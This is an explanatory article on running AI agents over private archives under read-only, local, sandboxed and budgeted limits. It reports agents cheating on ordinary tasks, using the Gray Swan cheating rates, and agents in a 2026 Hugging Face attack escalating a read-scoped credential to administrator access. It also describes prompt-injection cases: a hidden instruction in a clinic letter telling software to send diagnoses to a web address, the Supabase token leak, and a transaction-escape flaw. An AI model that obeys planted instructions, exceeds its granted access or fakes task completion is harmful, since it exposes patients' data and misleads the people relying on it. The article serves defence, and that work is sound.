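# Read-only, local and bounded execution for AI agents working on private data

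## How a language model searches a private archive, and how that can go wrong

Clinics, law firms and companies hold more private text than anyone on their staff could read, and some now search it with a language model. A language model is a computer system that takes in text and continues it in small units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. It only produces text, so to search anything it needs a surrounding program that carries out what it writes, such as a query, and returns the result. This kind of program is called an agent. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. The private collection that the agent searches is called its archive.

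An agent with access to an archive can leak it, damage it or run up a very large bill. The people who deploy agents therefore restrict them, for example by letting them read but not write, keeping them on the machines where the data are already stored, or capping the amount of work they can do.

### One question, from start to finish

A doctor at a clinic with 40,000 letters on file might want to know which patients reported a side effect after switching drugs. At about 1,500 tokens each, the letters total about 60 million tokens. A language model cannot read them all at once, because its context window limits how much text it can take in during one call. A window of one million tokens would hold a sixtieth of the archive.

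The agent begins by searching for the words "side effect". The model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request for an action that the surrounding program can perform. The program runs the search and puts the matching passages into the context window. This search misses many side effects because doctors write phrases like "dry cough since the new tablets" without calling the cough a side effect. No list of search words will catch every such phrase, so finding them all requires reading every letter.

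The agent searches the archive through a REPL, an interactive programming session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. The archive is stored as a variable, so the model can write code that refers to it without loading it all into its context window. The model writes one line to count the letters and another to print three of them to see their layout. Then it writes code that splits the archive into 2,000 slices of 30,000 tokens, with twenty letters in each, and starts a separate model call on each slice to list any patient who had a complaint after switching drugs.

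A sub-call is a model call started by another model call or by code that a model wrote. The 2,000 sub-calls here are leaf calls, since each reads its slice and starts no further calls. The root model is the call that received the doctor's question and directs the rest. After the leaf calls return their lists, the root model writes a little more code to merge them and answers the doctor. Researchers use the term "recursive language model" for this arrangement, in which a model writes code that calls models on parts of a stored input.

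The run can fail even without an attacker. Suppose one letter records a patient's change of drug in March and another records the rash in June. Unless the root model sorts the letters by patient first, the two may end up in different slices. No leaf call then receives both, and the answer omits the patient.

### Three harms and two causes

Now suppose that one of the 40,000 letters is a referral from outside, and that someone has hidden an instruction below the signature in type too pale for a person to notice. The instruction directs any software that processes the letter to collect the names and diagnoses of other patients and send them to a web address.

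Disclosure of this sort is one of three distinct harms. An agent can also alter the data, or exhaust computing time, money or the capacity of a shared server. Planted instructions can cause any of these harms, as can the agent's own errors and shortcuts.

| Harm | Through planted instructions | Through the agent's own error or shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosed | The agent sends diagnoses to an attacker's web address | The agent pastes whole letters into an outside translation service to save effort |
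| Data altered | The agent deletes an allergy from a patient's record | The agent "tidies up" apparent duplicates and deletes real letters |
| Resources exhausted | Every leaf call starts reading the archive again from the beginning | A loop retries an unreadable slice without end |

The right-hand column matters as much as the left. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in them, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those runs measured cheating, which need not involve a leak or a deletion. The nearest equivalent in the clinic would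 be an agent that reads 200 slices and answers as though it had read 2,000.

Passwords do little against either cause. The agent has to log in to the archive to do its job, and it can then use the same login for whatever else it does. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

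### Why a model obeys a letter

Prompt injection is text in the data that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that this happens because the operator's rules, the user's question and the document all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into an ordinary form field. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safety training. A clinic whose staff would never attempt a jailbreak is still exposed to injection, because an attacker only needs to get a letter containing instructions into its files.

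*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of such attacks, formalizes the idea. A model's context consists of a system prompt *s* from the operator, a user message *u*, and data segments *d*. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as material. The attacker writes into *u* in direct injection and into *d* in indirect injection, which is the clinic's case. The survey also counts the answers of sub-calls as data, so the model should not follow instructions in them. In the clinic, the root model should therefore trust a leaf call's list no more than the letters the list came from.

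Blocking known attack texts offers little protection because attackers can reword them freely. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible texts of fifty tokens. Willison criticizes filters whose vendors claim to stop 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft confirmed the flaw. In a public contest in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, The Decoder reported. More than 62,000 succeeded, including one that made an agent retrieve another patient's height, weight and diagnoses.

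### How often injections succeed in 2026

Developers have since trained their models to resist injection, with some success. For the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic used a new benchmark built with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to TechFeed, the benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces, and draws on 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

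Other developers' models did worse on the same test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within fifteen. If the fifteen attempts were independent, the success rate would rise from 3.1% to about 38%. The lower figure suggests that attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. The clinic can therefore learn little about its own agent from an average, because the agent's situation may resemble a scenario where attacks often succeed or one where they usually fail.

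Gray Swan's tracker is newer and does not depend on a developer's reporting. iAfrica reports that attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and open-weight models as a group were easier to manipulate. This is a problem for a clinic that wants to keep its letters on its own machines, because open-weight models are the ones it can host.

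The low figures also depend on who is attacking. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers had hardened with a training method called PIPETTE. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against these models less than half a percent of the time. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases, which the researchers had picked as known weak spots. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Once the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

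Human attackers achieve the same result through persistence. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection, in which attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each.

Willison (2026) now accepts that training makes injection much harder. Even after 6,000 failed attempts, he still advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. The arithmetic supports his caution. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.05%, but that limit doesn't apply to a cleverer attack that nobody tried.

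### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse every planted instruction, so safety also depends on what the agent could do after obeying one. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft. The agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft.

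The clinic's letters are private data, and some are also untrusted content because they come from outside. The agent has to read them to do its job, so the outward channel is the only one of the three ingredients the clinic can remove. Willison points out that any web request can serve as that channel, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. Even an agent that only displays an answer to the doctor can leak a diagnosis, if the answer contains an image address with the diagnosis written in it and the software displaying the answer fetches the image.

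Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a design rule to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check.

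The main difference is that Meta's rule also covers an agent's power to change state. If instructions in the planted letter make the agent delete an allergy from a record, the harm is done even though nothing leaves the clinic and Willison's combination is incomplete. Willison welcomed this addition, but in *New prompt injection papers* he objected that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe when private data were absent, although an agent can still damage things that are not private.

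Two gaps matter more for the clinic. An agent that follows a planted instruction to reread the whole archive sends nothing out and changes no record, so it can satisfy Meta's rule and still use up a year's computing budget. Meta also expressly leaves out the agent's own mistakes and any false statements that an injection puts into its answer. Meta classes those false statements as a lower-consequence outcome, but a clinic looking for drug reactions might consider them more serious.

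### Five limits

The limits that people place on such agents come down to five.

- Read-only: the agent can read the records in the archive but has no means of adding, changing or deleting any.
- Local: every step that touches the data, model calls included, runs on machines that the holder of the archive controls.
- Isolated: the agent's code runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions the code can reach.
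- Bounded: a budget, meaning a fixed maximum of calls, tokens, time or money for the whole run, ends the run from outside the model once it is spent.
- No general code: the model cannot write and run programs of its own, and chooses instead from an operator library, a small fixed set of checked operations such as split, filter, map and combine.

The five limits are independent, so an agent with a strict sandbox may still be unsafe in other respects. We can see this by removing one limit at a time from the clinic's agent and keeping the other four.

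Without the read-only limit, the operator library might include an operation that corrects a field in a letter. The agent could then overwrite a recorded allergy, even while running in a sandbox on the clinic's server and staying within its budget.

An agent that is not local may send each slice to a commercial model over the internet. A normal run then sends all 60 million tokens off-site, with no attacker involved. This can happen even though the sandbox has no network access, because the trusted program around it makes the model calls and does have access.

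Without isolation, the checked operations run as an ordinary process with the server's full rights. A malformed attachment that exploits a bug in the file reader then gives an attacker those rights, even though the model wrote no code.

Without a budget, a map operation can contain another map operation. If it does, each of the 2,000 sub-calls goes through all 2,000 slices again, adding four million calls and 120 billion tokens, even though every call is local, sandboxed and read-only.

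In the final case, the model writes its own Python while the other four limits stay in force. It filters the letters by date with code that nobody has checked. If that code confuses the day with the month, the doctor receives a list that looks complete but is missing letters.

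## Read-only access

An agent's access is read-only if it can read records but has no way to add, change or delete them. This depends on the whole path from the agent to the archive. Suppose the clinic keeps its letters in a database. The model writes a query, and a connector, a program that offers the database to the agent as a tool, passes it to the database server. The server checks the connector's login, runs the query and reads the files that hold the letters. A block on writing at one of these points works only if every route to the letters goes through it. If the connector's login can't write to the database but the agent also has a tool for editing files on the same server, the agent's access isn't read-only.

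Read-only access stops an agent from changing private records, but the agent can still reveal them, for example by copying a diagnosis into an email. Supabase, a database hosting company, offers a read-only mode in its connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. According to its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), prompt injection remains the leading concern even in this mode.

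### Seven places to enforce it

The clinic can enforce the limit in seven places, listed in the table roughly from weakest to strongest. A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and a role is a database account with its own permissions, called grants.

| Place | Who enforces it | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model, if it complies | Anything the login can change |
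| Text filter on queries | The connector | Anything a query can change in a wording the filter misses |
| Parser that admits certain statements | The connector | Anything an admitted statement can change through a function |
| Read-only transaction | The database, until the transaction ends | Temporary tables and outside systems |
| Role with restricted grants | The database, for the whole login | Session settings, and data that a privileged function can change |
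| Read-only mount | The operating system | Files that the agent can reach by another route |
| Copy or snapshot | Whoever keeps the copy apart from the original | The copy |

An instruction such as "you cannot write" in the prompt does not prevent the model from writing, and a planted letter can contain a conflicting instruction. Supabase's connector similarly wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and the company experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Supabase says these measures lowered the risk but did not eliminate it.

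A text filter works outside the model, but it catches only the wordings its author anticipated. In September 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published two bulletins about its connector for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source SQL database. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the connector's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so a crafted query could modify data despite the read-only restriction. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a way to bypass the same component and run operating-system commands on the database's host machine. The second flaw affected only connectors that logged in as an administrator or with a specific right to run programs on the server. The database would have blocked those commands from a connector with an ordinary role, even though the filter had failed.

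A parser analyses a query's grammar and can refuse everything except, say, SELECT, the SQL command that retrieves rows. Rewording a deletion then doesn't get it past the check. But the parser has to interpret SQL exactly as the database does, and a SELECT can call functions that do more than retrieve rows. The news site Forkast reported that the parser in the connector Postgres MCP Pro missed some calls to functions that read the server's files.

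People disagree about how far to trust parsers. *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, from the documentation for the query-checking tool HeimdaLLM, says parsing is one of only two approaches that could in theory stop every unsafe query. Forkast argues that no check inside a connector is equivalent to a boundary enforced by the database. The evidence so far favours Forkast's view. *MCP Servers for SQL*, a guide by the vendor Draxlr, reports that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand got around the read-only restrictions of 14 SQL connectors in 2026. Parsers are still useful for things database grants can't do, such as adding a row limit to a query.

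### What a read-only transaction permits

When the database itself enforces the limit, the server checks each operation as it runs, so the wording of the query no longer matters. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a page of the official manual, lists the commands that the server refuses in a read-only transaction:

- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM, which add, change or remove rows, unless they would write to a temporary table
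- all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands, which make, change or remove tables and other objects
- COMMENT, GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE, which annotate objects, change permissions or empty a table
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, which run another command, if that command is on this list

The PostgreSQL manual describes read-only mode for transactions as a "high-level notion of read-only that does not prevent all writes to disk". A read-only transaction can still write to a temporary table, but that table belongs to one session and disappears afterwards, so writing to it doesn't change the clinic's letters. Less obviously, an ordinary read-only transaction can also send notifications to other sessions, according to the manual's *Hot Standby* page. If one of the clinic's programs edits a record when it receives a notification, the agent can write indirectly.

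An earlier edition of the manual wrongly implied that read-only transactions could advance a sequence, the counter that generates record numbers. Ishii (2017) tried it, got an error and submitted a correction. Before relying on a restriction, the clinic can test it in the same way on a copy of its database.

A read-only transaction protects the data only until it ends. Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL, released in November 2024, ran every query inside such a transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that the connector accepted several commands in one request, and that one of them could end the transaction. The remaining commands then ran with the login's full rights, which could include deleting every table.

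A role without write grants would have stopped the deletions, but an attacker could still have changed the settings of the connection, which the connector kept open and reused for later requests. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could set the time limit so low that other users' queries failed. The repaired code therefore accepts one command per request and discards the connection afterwards.

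An outside researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the first release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the connector, but the published package remained unpatched. In August people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

A clinic can also make every transaction in a session read-only by default, but an individual transaction can override this. *Safe data access*, a guide from the agent-framework maker Agno, therefore treats ownership and grants as the security boundary and the read-only setting as an extra protection.

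### Roles, mounts and copies

A restricted role applies to the whole login, so the agent can't escape its limits by closing a transaction. AWS calls it the strongest control and recommends granting a read-only agent the rights to connect to the database, use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables), and select rows from those tables. AWS also advises forcing read-only transactions for that role and never connecting as an administrator. A role protects the data only while the agent can't obtain a stronger one. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents raised a read-scoped credential to administrator access.

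The doctor may want to save the agent's list of patients, which requires write access. Agno recommends using a separate agent for this, with a role that can write only to its own schema. A person approves irreversible actions but not reads, so that they don't get used to clicking yes. If a planted letter makes the reading agent request a false entry, that entry may end up in the saved lists, but the letters remain unchanged.

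If the letters are ordinary files, the clinic can mount the disk that holds them as read-only on the agent's machine. The operating system then rejects any program's attempt to write through that mount. The protection fails if the agent gains administrator rights and remounts the disk as writable, or if it can write to the same files through a shared network folder. A running database needs a different arrangement, because its server writes to its own files even while it answers queries.

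If the agent works on last night's copy of the records and has no connection to the original, it can damage only the copy, which the clinic can replace. The drawbacks are that the agent misses this morning's letters and the clinic has a second set of private records to guard.

PostgreSQL also supports a hot standby, a second server that continuously copies the main server's changes and answers only read queries. Sessions on the standby are more restricted than an ordinary read-only transaction, because they can't write to temporary tables, send notifications or turn the restriction off. However, if the main server fails and the standby takes over, it begins to accept writes, including from sessions that were already open. An agent logged in with a powerful role could then delete letters, so the clinic should restrict the agent's role on the standby too.

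### The Supabase case

An agent can also leak data by writing it somewhere an outsider can read. In 2025 a team called General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase's connector, as Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. In the scenario, a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, and one ticket contains an outsider's planted instructions. The assistant reads a private table of access tokens and posts its contents as a new message in the ticket, where the outsider can see them.

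The developer's assistant had far more access than the task required. *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by the security vendor Pomerium, describes each party's permissions. The outsider could create only their own ticket and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The assistant used a database role that could run any query on any table and was exempt from row-level restrictions.

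Supabase responded that those restrictions had remained fully enforced and that no customer had reportedly suffered a leak through the connector. It also acknowledged that the connector in the demonstration had higher privileges. The restrictions therefore didn't apply to the account the assistant was using.

Willison points out that a read-only configuration would have removed the route by which the tokens leaked. The assistant could still have read them, though, and might have leaked them another way. Giving the assistant the support staff's role would have prevented both the reading and the leak, because that role couldn't read the token table.

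Supabase recommends the current read-only setting, which runs queries as a read-only database user and disables the connector's other tools for making changes. It also advises developers never to connect agents directly to live production data, and to use development databases or anonymized data instead. That suits a programmer testing an application, but the clinic's doctor is asking about real patients, so the clinic has to decide which records the agent may read.

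### Narrowing what the agent can read

The clinic can narrow the agent's access with a view, a stored query that behaves like a table. For example, it can define a view containing only the past two years' letters and grant the agent access to that view but not to the underlying table.

A column grant lets a role read some columns of a table and not others. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives the example of a table of user accounts. A user named Alice can read names and phone numbers but not the column of hashed passwords, and if she asks for the whole table, the server returns an error. Column grants are less useful for letters, because a patient's name, diagnosis and complaint are usually in the same block of text.

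Row-level security restricts a role to certain rows. The table's owner defines a condition, called a policy, which the server normally tests on each row before applying the conditions in the user's query. If the owner turns the feature on without defining a policy, ordinary roles can't read any rows. A policy for the clinic might require the name in a letter's "doctor" column to match the current database user, so each doctor sees only their own patients' letters.

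This policy fails if the agent uses one shared service account for every doctor. The current user is then always the agent's account, so the database can't distinguish between doctors. For the agent to work for all of them, an administrator has to let that account read every letter. The clinic can avoid this by running each query with the permissions of the doctor who asked, minus the right to edit records.

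PostgreSQL never applies these policies to superusers or to roles with a bypass attribute, and normally doesn't apply them to the table's owner. A view can also bypass them unintentionally, because it usually reads the underlying table with the view owner's rights. If an administrator owns the view, it may return letters that the doctor's policy would have excluded.

Row-level security can also make an answer wrong without warning. An agent that asks for all patients with a rash receives only the rows the policy allows, and may report that count as the clinic's total. PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would filter the results. The manual suggests it for backups, where missing rows could be disastrous, and the clinic could use it for questions meant to cover the whole archive.

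All these controls judge one query at a time, and a series of permitted queries can reveal more than any one of them.

### Row limits and statement timeouts

A permitted read can still exhaust a server's resources. A query that compares each of the 40,000 letters with every other makes about 800 million comparisons. HeimdaLLM gives a simpler example, a function that only waits, called with a delay of 999,999 seconds (more than eleven days).

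A row limit caps the number of rows a query returns, which keeps the agent from receiving too much text. It may not save the server much work, since finding the ten longest letters still requires measuring all 40,000. If 1,300 letters match a query and the limit is 1,000, the agent may mistake the 1,000 it receives for the complete set. The connector can prevent this by requesting one row more than the limit and telling the agent when that extra row exists.

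A statement timeout stops a command that runs too long, but PostgreSQL leaves it off by default. According to the settings reference postgresqlco.nf, the timeout applies to each statement separately, and ordinary users can change it. An agent with unrestricted SQL could therefore remove its own time limit, so the connector has to either refuse commands that change settings or cancel slow queries from outside the session. Bytebase's *Postgres Timeout Explained* describes a setting, available since version 17, that ends a session if a whole transaction lasts too long.

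Neither timeout limits the total server time. With a one-minute limit per query, 2,000 queries of 59 seconds each would still use almost 33 hours, and only a budget for the whole run would stop them.

Moving the agent to a hot standby takes most of this load off the main server. But long queries there can conflict with incoming updates, forcing the standby to delay the updates or cancel the query. PostgreSQL has a setting that avoids many of these cancellations by making the main server keep deleted rows for longer, which can make its tables larger. A long query on the standby can therefore still affect the main server, even though it changes no data.

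### Logs, functions and outside services

Many databases write a log entry whenever someone reads a record. This is compatible with read-only access as long as the log isn't part of the archive. A PostgreSQL standby also updates statistics and internal markers while it answers queries, without changing any data values. Logging is desirable, and Supabase recommends it for every query an agent makes. But if the clinic keeps the log in a folder that the agent searches, each query adds a record to the archive, and today's search for "rash" will find yesterday's question about rashes. The log also needs its own protection, because queries can contain patients' names.

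Stored functions, which are small programs kept in the database, are harder to classify because a query that looks like a simple SELECT can call one. PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* says that functions belong by default to a category that "can do anything, including modifying the database". According to CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL*, some functions run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, so an agent without write grants could still use one to edit a letter.

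A read-only transaction would block that edit, so it is worth combining with a restricted role. But the transaction doesn't control what a function does outside the database. Even on a hot standby, a function may write to a remote database. For access to be read-only, the agent must be unable to call any function that changes the archive, directly or through another system. The clinic therefore has to check which functions the agent's role can run. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* also recommends tight control over who can create functions.

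A search tool might send the doctor's query to an outside service that suggests related medical terms. The agent's access is still read-only because the letters don't change, even if the query names a patient and the service keeps a copy. To prevent that disclosure, the clinic has to run the search on its own machines.

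## Local processing

Running the search on the clinic's own machines keeps the doctor's query in the building, but the search is only one step of the run. To know whether an agent is local, the clinic has to ask which machine stores the data, which runs the code and which runs the model. A vendor might call a product local even if the clinic's machines only store the data, or store the data and run the code while the model runs elsewhere.

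An agent can be local in both of those senses and still disclose all the data. If the letters and the REPL stay on the clinic's machines but the model is hosted (run on its provider's computers), the 2,000 leaf calls still send all 60 million tokens to the provider. Encryption protects the letters in transit, but the provider's machine decrypts them so that the model can process them.

The leaf calls carry nearly all of that text, so the clinic would send out far less of it if it ran those calls itself and used a hosted model only as the root.

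### Who can read the letters

The clinic has four main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | What leaves the clinic | Who could read it | What the clinic relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model under contract | Every slice | The provider's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems | The provider's promises and internal controls |
| Hosted model in attested hardware | Every slice | Nobody else, if the hardware and software work as claimed | Chip makers, and outsiders who inspect the software |
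| Model on the clinic's machines | Nothing | The clinic's administrators, and anyone who breaks in | The clinic's own security |
| Local model reads, hosted model plans | The question and the local model's replies | The provider | How little the replies contain |

Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, asks whether a service is private because of a promise about how it handles data or because of technical limits on what it can do. A contract is a promise, in which the provider may agree not to keep copies of the letters or train a model on them, and the clinic may be able to sue if the provider breaks it. But the provider's machines still hold the letters in readable form while the model runs, and the clinic can't check whether an employee looked at one.

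### Attested hardware

Attestation lets a machine prove cryptographically which software it is running. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. Apple publishes the software image of every production build (Willison, 2024). Before a phone sends any data, it checks the server's proof against this public record, and it refuses servers running software not in that record.

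The software must also keep people out. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user can ever see the data, including Apple's staff while the request is running, and that no trace remains afterwards in logs or debugging records. Apple therefore left out any remote shell, the tool an engineer would normally use to log in to a server and inspect it (quoted in Gruber, 2024).

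Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, called PCC's design far better than many existing ones. It noted that the claim that no data remain can hold only if Apple uses PCC to run finished models and not to train them, because training retains something of the data. Apple's description mentioned only running models.

In 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, which use processors from Intel and NVIDIA. A clinic's provider is more likely to have hardware of this kind than Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, proofs for the components that could leak data depend on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor's part isn't enough to forge them. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer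 preview period.

Attestation gives the clinic much stronger assurance than a contract, but it only identifies the software. The published software might still contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. Attestation doesn't prevent prompt injection either, because a model on an attested server can still follow instructions in a planted letter.

### The Minions protocol

The clinic can also divide the work between two models. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) paired a small model on the user's own machine with a large hosted model that never receives the full documents. They wanted to reduce the cost of the hosted model and state that they did not address privacy, but their protocol is the clearest example of separating reading from planning. It repeats three steps.

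1. The hosted model receives the question and writes a Python function. The function runs on the user's machine, where it cuts the documents into chunks and produces a list of jobs. Each job pairs one chunk with one simple instruction, such as "extract the total revenue for 2015, and abstain if it isn't there".
2. The small model carries out the jobs in parallel. For each one it either abstains or returns a short record with an explanation, a citation and an answer. The program discards the abstentions.
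3. The hosted model receives the remaining records. It either answers the question or starts another round, in which its new function can use the earlier jobs and replies to look more closely at a promising chunk. A cap on the number of rounds eventually forces an answer.

The function in the first step lets the hosted model divide up documents it hasn't seen. Fewer than fifteen lines of code can produce hundreds of jobs.

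An earlier version, called Minion, let the two models chat, but the small model couldn't follow the hosted model's complicated instructions about long documents. In a separate test with a model of 3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), splitting a compound instruction into separate requests raised performance by 56 points. Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered performance by 13%.

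Narayan and colleagues tested both versions on questions about financial reports, health records and scientific papers. The hosted model was GPT-4o, and the best small model was a Llama with 8 billion parameters.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Health records only | Average hosted cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 72.4% | 74.8% | $0.233 |
| Llama 8B alone | 44.4% | 46.8% | none |
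| Minion (free chat) | 63.0% | 63.5% | $0.008 |
| Minions (jobs on chunks) | 70.9% | 74.0% | $0.042 |

Minions therefore kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of its cost. The results date from early 2025 and use models that are now old, and the costs exclude the local machine and its electricity. The same small model did far better when a stronger model planned its work and combined its replies (second and fourth rows), and this comparison is probably more durable than the exact numbers.

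### What the local model's replies disclose

Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's letters describe a complaint after a change of drug, and the local model writes 100 tokens about each. The hosted model then receives 100,000 tokens instead of 60 million, a reduction of more than 99%. The local model has left out the appointment times and pleasantries, but the tokens it sends contain the patients' names, drugs and symptoms, which are the most sensitive part of the archive. The provider also learns from the question which side effect worries the clinic.

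The citation field can leak even more. An attacker could plant a letter with instructions for the local model to copy its whole slice into that field, and the text would leave through a channel the clinic deliberately opened. Each job has only one slice, so it can leak at most twenty letters. Even without an attacker, a hosted model could request too much, such as the full text of every letter that mentions a rash.

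Several settings that improve Minions' accuracy also send more text to the hosted model. Reducing the chunk size from 100 pages to 5 raised accuracy by 11.7 points and multiplied the hosted model's input by 2.4. Asking the small model for 32 attempts instead of one at each job raised accuracy by 7.4 points and multiplied the input by five, although many of those attempts presumably repeat the same facts.

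The clinic could limit what reaches the hosted model by fixing the format of the local model's replies. Each reply might contain only a code number for the patient, a drug from a list and a yes or no. The hosted model would then lose the explanation and citation, which Narayan and colleagues included so that it could check the local model's reasoning. A stricter option is for the hosted model to write only the function, while code on the clinic's server merges the replies. Only the question and a description of the letters' layout would then leave the clinic, but the hosted model couldn't detect that its first plan had failed.

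In either version, code written outside the clinic runs over the entire archive. The clinic has to isolate that code as carefully as it would any other untrusted code.

### A self-hosted system

The third arrangement keeps every model call on the clinic's own machines. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Leipzig University, where researchers use it to ask questions about their collection of scientific papers. Members uploaded 3,922 records, and a program that follows citations has expanded the collection to 68,500. The models run on two high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each.

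The papers, the search indexes, the models and the sandbox for generated code stay on the university's machines. The model that checks answers against their sources also runs there, because a hosted checker would receive the questions and answers. The machine with the papers accepts no incoming connections. It opens an outbound tunnel to the web server that displays the chat, and requests come back through that tunnel.

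Two kinds of data still leave the local machines. Chat traffic passes through a web server rented from another company, and when a user turns on web search, the query goes to a commercial search service. If the clinic copied this layout, the finished list of patients would pass through the rented server. Fischer and colleagues offer the system without its web server for groups that want to avoid the rented server.

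A switch on each request sets outbound access to off, scholarly databases only, or full. The program enforces this setting outside the model. This mattered in the tests because the models kept trying to search the web with access off, and the program refused and logged each attempt.

The system also limits what its main model receives. A separate reading agent processes the full text of a paper and returns a compact result. When a user asks for a table of values, the main model gets a handle (a reference to the stored data) and five sample rows. It then writes code that loads the values through the handle. Fischer and colleagues designed this to stop the model from miscopying or inventing numbers, but it would also suit a system split between local processing and a hosted root model, which could direct the analysis without receiving the full table. A clinic would have to withhold the sample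 rows from the hosted model, because they would contain data on five patients.

All the Leipzig groups can read the whole collection, so the system stores one summary of each paper and reuses it for everybody. This would be dangerous in a clinic where doctors may read only their own patients' letters, because the shared summaries would reveal other patients' information to them even if no data left the building.

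### What the Leipzig tests measured

Fischer and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 199 multiple-choice questions about biology papers in the collection.

| Model | Alone, without documents | Agent with outbound access off | Agent with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 34% | 70% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39% | 66% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41% | 48% | 56% |

Models of this size can evidently search and read documents well when the surrounding program is good. Putting the five best search results into the prompt worked worse than giving the models no documents, mainly because the Qwen models declined to answer and gpt-oss-20b usually stopped without answering.

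Turning off outbound access lowered the Qwen models' scores by 17 to 21 points. The clinic probably wouldn't see that drop, because the questions concerned published papers, which a web search can find, and its letters aren't on the web. A more serious worry is that the models remembered the papers from their training. To check this, the researchers asked 50 of the questions with the source papers removed and outbound access off. Qwen3.8's accuracy fell from 54% to 4%, and it usually declined to answer, so most of its correct answers depended on reading the papers.

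The tests are less informative about the doctor's question because each test question could be answered from a single paper, whereas the doctor needs every relevant letter out of 40,000. A system could score well on the tests and still miss a third of the patients. Speed also becomes a problem at that scale. With outbound access off, Qwen3.8 took 96 seconds per question on a machine shared with other users. If the clinic's server could process 5,000 tokens a second, reading the whole archive once would take more than three hours.

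### The capability gap

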